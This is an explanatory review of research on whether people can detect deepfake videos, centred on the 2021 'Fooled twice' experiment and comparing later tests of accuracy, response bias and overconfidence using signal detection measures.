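# "Fooled twice": the 2021 experiment on whether people can detect deepfakes, and what later tests show

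## Deepfakes and the measurement of detection before 2021

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence to pass as genuine. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who shared face-swapped videos on the site in 2017 and attracted a community of hobbyists (Somoray and Miller, 2023, *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*). They mostly made humorous or pornographic videos of celebrities, and some wrote software, such as FakeApp, that let people with very little programming experience do the same. By 2020, people were also worried about the use of deepfakes for fraud and election propaganda.

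How serious that worry is depends partly on whether ordinary viewers can tell a deepfake from an authentic (unmanipulated) video. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) reported an experiment in which 210 people tried to do so. They did only a little better than guessing, and they overestimated how well they had done. What this result means depends a good deal on the kind of deepfake they saw and how one scores their answers.

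### What a deepfake was around 2020

Most deepfake videos before 2021 altered existing footage. In a face swap, software puts one person's face on another person's head and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. In reenactment, the person keeps their own face, but software makes it copy someone else's expressions or mouth movements. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, built a large collection of forged faces using two methods of each kind.

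The usual tool for a face swap was an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. To swap Anna's face for Ben's, the maker trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder captures what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder captures one person's features. Encoding a frame of Anna and rebuilding it with Ben's decoder then produces Ben's face in Anna's pose. The software blends that face into the original frame, and the join is a common place for faults such as a second pair of eyebrows or a face that jitters against the head.

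Most of the face-swapped videos that researchers showed to viewers around 2020 came from autoencoders. Many accounts attribute deepfakes to a different technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images, another classifies images as real or generated, and training improves the two against each other. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes deepfakes as typically made with GANs, which is true of many static portraits.

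Neither technique, used this way, resembles the video generators of the mid-2020s, which produce a whole scene from a written description. Such a scene has no original footage, so viewers cannot look for a join around the face or compare the scene with an authentic version. The closest equivalent around 2020 was the still portrait of a person who does not exist. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, describe how a network learns the patterns common to thousands of faces and then makes new faces that fit them. They count these portraits as deepfakes too. The word now covers face swaps, generated portraits and generated scenes, but an accuracy figure for face swaps cannot be applied to generated scenes.

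### The DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset

Much of the research on human detection, including the 2021 experiment, used videos from a dataset that Facebook's AI group built to train and rank automatic detectors, described in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). The group filmed 3,426 paid actors, who agreed to let software manipulate their faces, talking in ordinary rooms and outdoors without professional lighting. From the footage of 960 of them, it made 128,154 ten-second clips, of which 104,500 were fakes. The group used several face-swapping methods and deliberately kept some poor results to represent low-effort fakes. Researchers can therefore make a detection test easy or nearly impossible, depending on which clips they choose.

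These clips appeal to psychologists because each fake has an authentic original. Researchers can show one viewer the original and another the manipulated version, with the same actor, room and speech, so that only the manipulation differs. The actors are also strangers to the viewers, who may have already seen a famous deepfake of a politician or may want to believe it. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this tendency to believe congenial content as a separate factor in judgments of truth. Clips of unknown people discussing nonpolitical subjects mostly remove that factor, but they also remove a cue that matters outside the laboratory, where viewers can often judge a politician's video by asking whether the politician would say such a thing.

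The dataset's base rate, the share of videos that are fake, is unrealistically high. Fakes make up about 84% of the training clips and half of the test clips. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the share in ordinary traffic may be below one in a million.

### Scoring a viewer's answers

The obvious measure of detection is accuracy, the share of videos, fake and authentic together, that a viewer classifies correctly. When half the videos are fake, guessing gives 50%, the chance level. But accuracy depends both on how well a person can distinguish the two kinds of item and on how inclined the person is to give one answer over the other, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in its entry on signal detection theory. The theory has a separate measure for each. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for any task in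 which people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

The calculation starts from two proportions. With fakes as the signal, the hit rate H is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of authentic videos that the viewer calls fake. Then

- accuracy = ½ + ½(H − F), if half the videos are fake
- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

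The function z turns a proportion into a standard normal score: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Behind the formulas is a simple picture. Every video gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, stronger on average for fakes, but with two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, and a d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means a leaning toward "authentic". (The text of Köbis and colleagues calls authentic videos the signal, but their positive c also means a leaning toward "authentic", which is what these formulas give with fakes as the signal.)

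Suppose a viewer watches ten fakes and ten authentic videos and answers "authentic" every time. The viewer's accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin, but the viewer catches none of the fakes, while a coin-tosser would catch about half. Both H and F are 0, and since z(0) is minus infinity, researchers usually add half a response to each count. Both rates then become 0.5/11, or about 0.045, which has a z of −1.69. So d′ is 0 and c is 1.69, compared with a c of 0 for the coin-tosser. If only one video in a million were fake, always answering "authentic" would be 99.9999% accurate and still catch no fakes.

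### What viewers could do before 2021

Rössler and colleagues ran one of the larger early tests. They showed 204 people, mostly computer science students, 60 still images each. Half the images were fake, and each appeared for two, four or six seconds. Accuracy was 68.7% on uncompressed images, 66.6% after light compression and 58.7% after heavy compression of the kind that makes a video look blocky. Köbis and colleagues cite 68.7% as the accuracy on high-quality images, but the set labelled "high-quality" is the lightly compressed one. An earlier test with 14 participants, in *FaceForensics* (2018), found accuracy of about 50% on heavily compressed images.

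*VideoForensicsHQ* (2020) then tested people on videos. Its 61 participants judged 39 clips: 13 authentic, 13 faked with a new high-quality method, and 13 faked with NeuralTextures, a reenactment method that Rössler and colleagues had also used. Both studies give enough detail to calculate d′ and c. The first three rows below cover the still images, with the four forgery methods weighted equally, and the last two cover the videos. All the values are approximate because they pool responses across viewers.

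| Material | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stills, uncompressed | 58.9% | 21.8% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Stills, light compression | 58.5% | 24.6% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Stills, heavy compression | 55.1% | 37.9% | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Videos, new high-quality fakes | 34.2% | 15.0% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Videos, NeuralTextures fakes | 85.7% | 15.0% | 2.10 | −0.02 |

Heavy compression cut viewers' sensitivity by more than half, mainly by increasing false alarms. Viewers still identified nearly as many fakes, but they judged more real faces to be fake, which accuracy figures alone do not show.

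Viewers called only 32.3% of uncompressed NeuralTextures stills fake, but they called even fewer real images fake (21.8%), so they did slightly better than chance at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.3). Rössler and colleagues describe the 32.3% as below chance, but a hit rate below 50% can come from reluctance to answer "fake" as easily as from inability to spot fakes. In another study, NeuralTextures videos fooled hardly anyone. Movement probably made the fakes easier to spot, although the two studies also differed in their viewers and in how the material was shown.

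*Deepfake detection* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2020) reports that viewers recognised only 24.5% of good-quality deepfake videos as fake, a figure based on the twelve hardest videos in the test. The two researchers picked 60 fakes from the DFDC material and sorted them by eye into five grades of difficulty, with twelve in each. Sixty people at their own research institute then judged batches of 40 clips, and could answer "I do not know". They recognised 71.1% of the fakes in the "easy" grade and correctly identified 82.2% of the originals as real. Because the researchers chose the hardest twelve for looking convincing, the 24.5% can't stand for deepfakes in general, though it is low for people who knew they were looking for fakes. Korshunov and Marcel also ran automatic detectors on the same clips. The detectors failed most on fakes that people spotted easily, so a clip that defeats the software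 may be no harder than usual for a human viewer.

The best result came from a different task. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2021, reports an experiment in which visitors to a public website saw pairs of photographs. A neural network had erased an object, such as a boat at sea, from one photograph in each pair. Visitors picked the altered photograph, and the site then showed them the right answer. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth and then levelled off. The pairs appeared in random order, so the improvement reflects learning rather than easier pictures later on.

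That is good evidence that feedback helps people detect one network's erasures, but much weaker evidence about faces in video. The two-picture format also raises scores. Viewers cannot lean toward "authentic", because one of the two pictures is certainly fake, and being able to compare them helps too. An unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 would score 69% on single images and 76% on pairs. Formats with more options have a lower chance level. Participants in *Head2Head++* (2020) picked out the one fake among three short clips 43.1% of the time, which is below 50% but above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

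### Doubting everything or believing one's eyes

None of these studies was designed to test whether unsure viewers more often mistake deepfakes for real videos or real videos for deepfakes. Köbis and colleagues drew two opposing predictions about this from earlier writing.

One prediction starts from the liar's dividend, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron's term for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake once people know that fakes exist. This works only if audiences have become suspicious of real recordings. People who have heard of deepfakes would then be more inclined to call any video fake, so the false-alarm rate would rise and c, the measure of response bias, would turn negative.

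The opposite prediction is that people still believe what they see. Nearly all the video people see is authentic, and they trust video more than text because it resembles the world more closely. On this view, they accept a video as real until they find clear evidence of tampering. They would therefore miss many fakes but rarely call a real video fake, and c would be positive. This is sensible in daily life, where fakes are rare, but it is an error when an experimenter has told viewers that half the videos are fake. Both predictions concern c, and either could be true at any level of d′.

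The researchers also asked whether people could do better if they tried, drawing on work on fake news. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, had already used the theory to separate ability from bias. According to one leading account in that field, people often believe a false headline because they haven't stopped to think about it. Experiments had found that prompting people to consider accuracy, or to deliberate, made them better at telling true headlines from false ones and less willing to share the false ones. If the same holds for deepfakes, viewers already have the ability to detect them but aren't using it, so anything that makes them care about the answer should raise d′. A warning about the harm deepfakes do, or a payment for correct answers, might work.

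The analogy is imperfect because a reader who slows down over a headline can check it against everything else they know, while someone watching a stranger talk for ten seconds has only the picture and sound to go on. If the traces of manipulation are too faint to see, watching more carefully won't help.

### Confidence

Poor detection does more damage if people don't know about it, since someone who trusts their own eye has little reason to check a video elsewhere. Psychologists distinguish three forms of overconfidence, and a person can show one without the others. Take a viewer who classifies 12 of 20 videos correctly:

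- Overestimation is believing that one got more answers right than one did: the viewer thinks the total was 15.
- Overprecision is being more certain of single judgments than their accuracy justifies: the viewer reports being 85% sure, on average, and is right 60% of the time.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among other people than one's results justify: the viewer claims a place in the top tenth and is in the middle.

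Testing for overprecision requires per-video confidence, the probability a viewer gives that a particular judgment is right, usually on a scale from 50 (a coin flip) to 100 (certainty). Testing for overestimation requires only one question at the end, about how many videos the viewer judged correctly. The early deepfake studies asked for neither. Korshunov and Marcel noticed that few people chose "I do not know" and took this as a sign that viewers feel sure, but people may well prefer guessing to admitting they don't know. The evidence on text was firmer. Köbis and colleagues note that people overrated their ability to tell AI-written from human writing, but that this overconfidence disappeared when they could earn money by judging themselves accurately.

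## The 2021 experiment and its results

Köbis and colleagues ran one online experiment with three groups. Before collecting data, they registered a sample size of 210 and their main predictions, which were that reading about the harms of deepfakes and being paid for correct answers would each raise accuracy, and that people would overrate their own performance. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and closed the study once 210 of the 233 people who started had finished. The average age was 35, 135 participants were women, and about 84% were British. Each person earned £2.50 for a session of about 19 minutes.

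### The task

The clips came from a website where MIT researchers let the public test how well they could spot deepfakes. According to MIT Media Lab's *Detect DeepFakes*, the site showed thousands of curated, high-quality videos from the DFDC dataset, some fake and some real. Köbis and colleagues describe this pool as the 3,000 videos that AI classifiers found hardest. They drew 16 at random, all about ten seconds long, showing unknown people and no political content. Korshunov and Marcel had found that detectors failed most on fakes that people spotted easily, so using videos that were hard for classifiers did not necessarily make the test hard for people.

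The researchers arranged the clips into two sets, each with eight fakes and eight authentic videos. Any clip that was fake in one set was authentic in the other. Each participant saw one set, with the clips in random order.

Participants were told that each video had a 50% chance of being a deepfake, and they had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before going on. After a practice round, they watched each video as often as they liked, said whether it was a deepfake, and rated their confidence on a slider from 50 to 100. They also answered a two-choice question about what happened in the video. They got 94.2% of these questions right, which suggests that most of them were paying attention.

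Participants were randomly assigned to one of the three groups. The 74 people in the control group had no extra incentive. Another 64 first read a short text by Chesney and Citron about the harm deepfakes can do, and had to answer a question about it. The remaining 72 could each win £3. At the end, the software picked one of each person's 16 answers at random and paid out if it was right, so each extra correct answer was worth about 19p on average.

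After the last video, everyone rated their motivation from 1 to 7 and estimated how many of the 16 videos they had judged correctly. An estimate within one of the true number earned 50p. The researchers didn't mention the estimate beforehand, because someone who knew about it could have tossed a coin for every video, estimated eight, and collected the 50p about 55% of the time.

### Accuracy

Participants judged 57.6% of the videos correctly, or 9.2 out of 16, where guessing would give 8. The difference is small but statistically significant. With 210 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 59%, above the 50% expected from guessing. The average sensitivity (d′) was 0.484. A viewer with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would get 59.6% right.

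The paper's subtitle, "People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can", is therefore stronger than the data support. The summary's more careful wording, "cannot reliably detect", fits better, especially when the clips are considered separately. Participants did significantly better than chance on only 5 of the 16 clips, with accuracy between 58.1% and 77.6%. On the other 11, accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 55.7%.

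Most of the above-chance performance came from four clips. Between 62% and 75% of viewers recognised the fake versions of these four, compared with 22% to 45% for the other twelve fakes. Pooling the published percentages gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the four clips and about 0.1 for the rest. Picking the best four after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but the overall average combines a few fakes that people could often spot with many they could barely tell from real videos.

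This affects how well the 57.6% applies to other deepfakes. The confidence interval above accounts for chance in which 210 people were recruited, but it treats the 16 clips as fixed. Treating the clips as the sample instead widens the interval to about 52% to 63%. A different random draw of clips, with one easy fake or with eight, could have produced a noticeably different overall accuracy. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report accuracy from 58% to 89% in studies of deepfake videos, which puts this experiment at the bottom of the range.

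### The leaning toward "authentic"

Participants answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, although they knew that the chance was 50%. The supplement to the paper gives the two rates needed to work through the calculation: viewers called 40.2% of the fakes fake (H) and 24.9% of the authentic videos fake (F). So

- accuracy = ½ + ½(0.402 − 0.249) = 0.5765, or 57.65%
- d′ = z(0.402) − z(0.249) = −0.248 + 0.678 = 0.43
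- c = −½(−0.248 − 0.678) = 0.46

The accuracy matches the published figure, but the published d′ and c are higher, at 0.484 and 0.518. Köbis and colleagues calculated both measures for each participant and then averaged them, while the sums above pool everyone's answers first. Pooling first doesn't affect accuracy, since everyone judged the same number of fakes and authentic videos, but it changes d′ and c because z is not a linear function.

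Suppose two viewers each have a d′ of 1, but one is reluctant to answer "fake" (H = 50%, F = 16%) and the other is eager to (H = 84%, F = 50%). Their pooled H of 67% and F of 33% give a d′ of 0.88, lower than either viewer's own. For this reason, Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and bias, but the participants in this experiment varied a lot in bias.

Fourteen viewers answered "authentic" to every video. The researchers used psycho, a package for the statistics language R. By default, it adjusts the rates of zero that such viewers produce, according to R Documentation's *Dprime (d') and Other Signal Detection Theory indices*. This adjustment gives each of the fourteen a d′ of 0 and a c of about 1.6. Leaving them out would lower the average c from 0.518 to about 0.44, so these viewers cannot account for the result.

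The leaning explains most of the failure to catch fakes but little of the low overall accuracy. Without it, viewers with the same average sensitivity would have caught about 60% of the fakes instead of 40%. But they would also have called about 40% of the authentic videos fake instead of 25%, so total accuracy would have risen by only two percentage points.

The results favour "seeing is believing" over general suspicion, the two predictions that Köbis and colleagues set against each other. Why people lean this way is less clear. The researchers suggest that viewers may have assumed the same odds as in everyday life. They think the leaning probably isn't deliberate, because participants had shown that they knew about the 50% chance. That inference is weak, because viewers can know the odds without using them. A viewer could deliberately follow the rule "call it fake only if I see a fault"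 and, seeing few faults, mostly answer "authentic", whatever the odds.

People who read the text on harms answered "fake" 3.5 percentage points more often than the control group. The text might have made them more suspicious, but the standard error was 3.3 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or with a rise of up to 10 points.

### The warning and the bonus

Neither incentive produced a clear gain in accuracy.

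| Group | People | Correct, of 16 | d′ | c | Motivation, 1–7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 74 | 9.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 6.19 |
| Text on harms | 64 | 9.34 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 6.09 |
| £3 bonus | 72 | 9.24 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 6.25 |

Köbis and colleagues conclude that poor detection comes from inability, not from lack of motivation. This is hard to establish because motivation was already above 6 out of 7 in the control group (last column), and neither the text nor the bonus raised it significantly. The experiment therefore cannot show how a change in motivation would affect detection. The researchers acknowledge this ceiling and point out that people on Prolific tend to be conscientious.

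The financial incentive was also small. Someone in the bonus group who raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, which would more than double the average viewer's advantage over guessing, could expect to earn 30p more.

The sample size also limited what the experiment could detect. The researchers calculated that it gave them an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium difference between groups, which here means a gain of about five percentage points in one group, or nearly one extra video out of 16. They could easily have missed a smaller gain. Even five points would be a substantial improvement, since the control group scored only seven points above chance.

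Some other results do fit the inability account. In the supplement, Köbis and colleagues report that people who replayed videos more often were no more accurate, and that accuracy did not improve over the 16 rounds. More motivated people were slightly more accurate, by 1.4 percentage points for each step on the seven-point motivation scale. Somoray and Miller cite this as a sign that motivation matters, but the relationship is not significant at the usual 5% level. The safest reading is that people who already say they are trying hard do not get much better when offered a small bonus or given a warning.

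### Confidence in single answers

Average confidence ranged from 73.7% to 82.5% across the clips, while accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 77.6%. Over all 16, people were about 78% sure and 58% correct. Confidence came close to accuracy on only three clips, which were also the three that people judged best. (The paper lists clip 4 among them, but its accuracy was 52.9% and its confidence 78.2%, so the researchers evidently meant clip 10.)

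The slider probably accounts for some of the 20-point gap, so the overprecision may be less severe than it looks. The scale starts at 50, which makes sense for a choice between two answers, since anyone who thinks they are probably wrong should switch. But when accuracy is close to 50%, errors in using the scale can only make people look overconfident. Someone who is purely guessing is perfectly calibrated at 50, and any other setting counts as overconfidence. Someone who moved the slider at random would average 75. Somoray and Miller, who used a similar slider, raise the related problem that people tend to choose the middle of a scale, which here is also 75.

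But the slider can't easily account for the difference in confidence between the two answers. The table shows the supplement's confidence figures alongside how often each answer was correct, calculated from H and F.

| Answer | Share correct | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Authentic" | 56% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| "Fake" | 62% | 75.7% | 70.6% |

Viewers were 79.2% sure when they accepted a deepfake as real and 79.8% sure when they accepted an authentic video, a difference that is not significant. They were "fooled twice" in the sense that they took the fake for a real video and could not tell from their own confidence that they were wrong. Confidence was more informative when they answered "fake", since they were five points surer when they were right than when they were wrong.

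People were also more confident when they answered "authentic", even though that answer was less often correct than "deepfake". In everyday life, however, most videos are authentic, so 79% confidence in that answer would be too low.

### The estimate of the total

Participants were much less overconfident on the paid question at the end. They overestimated their scores by about two-thirds of a video on average, according to the counts plotted in the paper. This difference is statistically significant (t = 2.62, p = .009), but it is four percentage points, compared with 20 on the slider. The same people's confidence in their individual answers adds up to about 12.4 correct videos, whereas they estimated about 9.9 and got 9.2.

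Köbis and colleagues call the evidence for inflated beliefs "remarkably robust" because it appeared both with and without payment. However, the size of the effect differed so much that no single figure can describe participants' overconfidence. Payment may have made people more careful. Thinking about 16 answers together may also have reminded them that guessing would get about eight right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the paid question differed from the slider in both respects. It also had no question about how participants ranked themselves against others, so it provides no evidence on overplacement.

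The people who scored lowest were also the most overconfident, with a correlation of −0.475 between overconfidence and the number of correct answers. The researchers interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to recognize this.

Much of this correlation arises because overconfidence is calculated as a person's estimate minus their score. If everyone estimated 10, with no insight into how they did, those who scored 6 would be overconfident by 4 and those who scored 12 would be underconfident by 2. The correlation between score and overconfidence would be −1, even though the low scorers had no less insight than the high scorers.

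Given the spread of scores and estimates in this experiment, the correlation would have been about −0.50 even if people's estimates had been unrelated to their scores. The observed correlation was −0.475, so people had almost no idea how well they had done, whether they did well or badly. They could hardly have known, because 16 videos are too few to separate skill from luck. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.9 videos, and chance alone would have produced about 2 if all 210 people had been equally skilled.

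Köbis and colleagues concede that the effect is "often partially mechanical", since people with low scores have more room to overestimate them. Somoray and Miller note that some psychologists consider the Dunning-Kruger effect in general an artefact of this kind of analysis.

### Limitations the researchers give

Besides the ceiling on motivation, Köbis and colleagues name the content of the videos as a limitation. They left out political and ideological material to measure perception without emotional involvement, but many deepfakes in circulation are political or ideological, or show something surprising. They suggest showing politicised deepfakes to people of different political views, which would also give a wider range of motivation. They also ask whether people outside Western countries would be as overconfident, which a mostly British sample cannot show.

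## Repeat tests of accuracy, bias and confidence, 2022 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2021 experiment, with the same clips, instructions and payments. The closest is an online experiment that Somoray and Miller ran in 2022 with 454 people. They used clips from the same dataset, made sure nobody saw both the authentic and deepfake versions of a clip, and asked participants to rate their confidence on a similar slider. Each person judged ten deepfakes and ten authentic videos, and the deepfakes came from the harder grades in Korshunov and Marcel's scheme. About half the participants, chosen at random, first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looks as old as the hair and eyes.

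Participants judged 60.7% of the videos correctly, three points more than in 2021, but a different selection of clips could easily produce a difference that small. The tips had little, if any, effect. Accuracy was 61% with them and 60% without, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about four points. Part of the control group may have read similar advice, because some people had posted detection tips in the comments under the study's advertisements.

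Participants no longer leaned toward answering "authentic". They called 51% of the videos real, compared with 67.4% in 2021. This and the accuracy figure imply that they identified about 60% of the fakes (40% in 2021) but also called about 38% of the authentic videos fake (25% in 2021). Their sensitivity was only slightly higher, with a pooled d′ of about 0.54, compared with 0.43 in 2021.

Somoray and Miller suggest that their participants were more motivated. These were unpaid volunteers from Reddit, Facebook and Instagram who knew they would get a score at the end, so they may have looked harder instead of assuming that a video was real. In a deepfake experiment by Groh's group, people who found the website on their own also did slightly better than recruits from Prolific (69% against 66%).

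Curiosity may explain a few points of accuracy, but it doesn't explain the missing bias well. The 2021 participants already rated their motivation above 6 out of 7, and those who could win a bonus leaned toward "authentic" almost as much as those who could not. The instructions may matter more. Somoray and Miller told people that exactly half of the 20 videos would be deepfakes, whereas Köbis and colleagues describe telling people that each video had a 50% chance of being one. Someone who knows the exact count and has answered "real" for twelve of the first fifteen videos has a reason to answer "deepfake" for most of the rest. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

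### Accuracy on old and new deepfakes

A much larger test with the same dataset gave similar accuracy. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 70 clips to 1,901 students, about half of whom watched without sound. The students judged 63% correctly: 75% of the authentic videos and 50% of the deepfakes.

The researchers also ran two automatic detectors on these clips, and the students beat both. One detector, built on the FaceForensics work, scored 49%. It flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the authentic videos. The other scored 39%. The researchers had deliberately chosen detectors that were not trained on this dataset, so the result mainly shows how poorly those detectors transfer to unfamiliar videos. With still portraits, a neural network classified 97% of real and GAN-generated faces correctly, compared with 49% for 2,203 students. People may benefit from cues in movement that a photograph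 lacks, but the two comparisons also used different detectors and different kinds of fake.

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, give averages close to the 2021 figure. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering audio, images, text and video. Overall accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), and accuracy for video was 57.3% (47.8% to 66.6%).

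Because these intervals include 50%, Diel and colleagues conclude that detection is not significantly above chance. Viewers in an individual study can still clearly beat chance, as they did in 2021. With so many participants, an interval 13 points wide must come mostly from differences between studies, which used different fakes, viewers and tasks, and these differences make the average uncertain.

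The meta-analysis also converts a pooled odds ratio of 0.64 into a detection accuracy of 39%, or 40% for video. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55.5% figure if they all measure accuracy on fake and authentic items together. Reluctance to answer "fake" could explain low accuracy on fakes alone, but not below-chance accuracy overall in a test with equal numbers of fake and authentic items.

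*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces alone, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was 56.1%, this time significantly above chance, and was higher for real faces than for fakes. The two averages are almost the same, so the disagreement over whether people beat chance reflects variation among the included studies more than people's ability to spot fakes.

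Most of that evidence predates convincing generated scenes. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production on 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, all silent. The AI clips came from three techniques:

- Text-to-video, which generates the whole scene from a written description. Viewers recognised 43% of these clips as AI.
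- Outpainting, which extends real footage beyond the edges of the original frame. Viewers recognised 49%.
- Image-to-video, which animates a still picture. Viewers recognised 79%.

Viewers also judged 64% of the real clips correctly, which brings overall accuracy to 60%, about the same as for face swaps. But they detected image-to-video clips much better (d′ of about 1.2) than text-to-video clips (d′ of about 0.2). They called 43% of text-to-video clips AI, but also 36% of real clips, so they could barely distinguish the two.

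These results don't establish that text-to-video is the most convincing technique, because there were only six clips of each kind and each technique used a different generator: Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video, Lightricks' LTX Video for image-to-video, and Alibaba's Wan VACE for outpainting. The 43% for text-to-video may reflect Veo 3 as much as the technique. Recognition also varied with subject matter. Viewers recognised outpainted nature clips 61% of the time but outpainted historical ones only 32% of the time, though each figure is based on just two clips.

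Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected far more judgments, though from few people. They took real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced their own versions of what happened next. Twenty students labelled the videos "real", "generated" or "uncertain", with three judging each video. They correctly labelled 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones.

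Reviewers recognised 75.8% of the videos from OmniWeaving, an open-source model, as AI-generated, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0, two commercial models. All twenty reviewers did worse on the commercial generators as a group than on the open-source ones.

These reviewers saw nearly 2,700 videos each, an unusual amount, and some could compare related ones. A real clip and its nine generated versions needed 30 judgments from 20 reviewers, so at least one reviewer must have seen more than one video with the same opening frame, and at most one of those could be real. An ordinary viewer who sees a single clip has no such help and might do worse.

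All five reviewers accepted 633 of the generated videos as real. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled with these. Asked for a simple real-or-fake answer, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on real videos) of 54.7% on this subset, compared with 61.2% on the full collection with the same mix of generators. This differs from Korshunov and Marcel's earlier finding that detectors failed most on fakes people spotted easily. Liang and colleagues then simulated how videos change as they spread online by recompressing them, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. Detectors specially trained for AI video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4% after it.

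Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested generated scenes on far more people. In November 2025 they recruited 973 American adults, using quotas to approximate the population by age, gender and race. Each person watched nine AI-generated and nine human-made silent clips, each about seven seconds long. The AI clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and showed everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes, such as someone making avocado toast.

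Accuracy in this test of Sora 2 and Veo 3 videos was 62.5%, slightly higher than for the face swaps of 2020, and the average d′ was 0.66. Xue and colleagues had first removed clips that looked obviously artificial, then used a pilot test to remove clips of unsuitable difficulty. Much of the similarity between old and new results probably comes from researchers choosing clips that are neither obvious nor impossible to detect. Accuracy figures from such tests therefore cannot show whether deepfakes in general have become harder to detect.

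### The leaning toward "authentic"

The six tests can be compared by calculating sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) from their pooled hit and false-alarm rates, where a hit is a fake called fake and a false alarm is a real item called fake. For the crisis videos, an "uncertain" answer counts as not calling the video fake. The rates for Somoray and Miller are calculated from their published accuracy and share of "real" answers.

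| Test | Fakes | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Köbis and colleagues | DFDC clips | 40% | 25% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Somoray and Miller | DFDC clips | 60% | 38% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | DFDC clips | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Three AI techniques | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Liang and colleagues | Generated crisis scenes | 60% | 23% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
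| Xue and colleagues | Generated everyday scenes | 62% | 37% | 0.64 | 0.03 |

None of these groups leaned toward "fake" on average, so these tests don't support the idea that people are generally suspicious of video. In the first three tests, people watched clips from the same dataset, yet c, the measure of bias, ranged from 0.03 to 0.46, which suggests that a strong leaning toward "authentic" isn't a fixed feature of human vision.

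Sarfraz and colleagues interpret their results as a bias toward assuming that videos are synthetic, because viewers called real clips AI 36% of the time, and real nature footage 52% of the time. But a false-alarm rate alone doesn't show a bias, because people who can't see the difference will make many errors in both directions. Viewers called about 57% of the AI clips AI, so about 47% of all their answers were "AI". If anything, they leaned very slightly toward calling videos real, although nobody had told them what share of the clips to expect to be AI.

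Individuals also differ widely from the average. Individual reviewers of the crisis videos caught between 18.8% and 87.5% of the generated videos and accepted between 13.7% and 93.3% of the real ones as real. About 90% of the videos were generated, but the reviewers as a group answered "generated" only 56% of the time. Answering "generated" every time would have raised their overall accuracy from about 61% to about 90%.

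The wording of the question can also change which answer people lean towards. In *Looks real, feels fake* (2024), 128 Americans watched interviews with famous actors. When the researchers asked outright whether a video was authentic or a deepfake, participants recognised more of the deepfakes but fewer of the authentic videos than when asked less directly. A direct question can also create unfounded doubt. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people who had watched an unaltered video said yes when asked if it was digitally altered. In everyday viewing nobody asks whether a video is fake, so people probably accept deepfakes more readily than they do in these experiments.

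### Confidence depends on the question

In three of the experiments, people said how sure they were of each answer and how many answers they expected to have right. The table gives the averages, with the totals converted to percentages.

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence per video | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Köbis and colleagues | 58% | 78% | 62% |
| Somoray and Miller | 61% | 74% | 51% |
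| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 64% | 62% |

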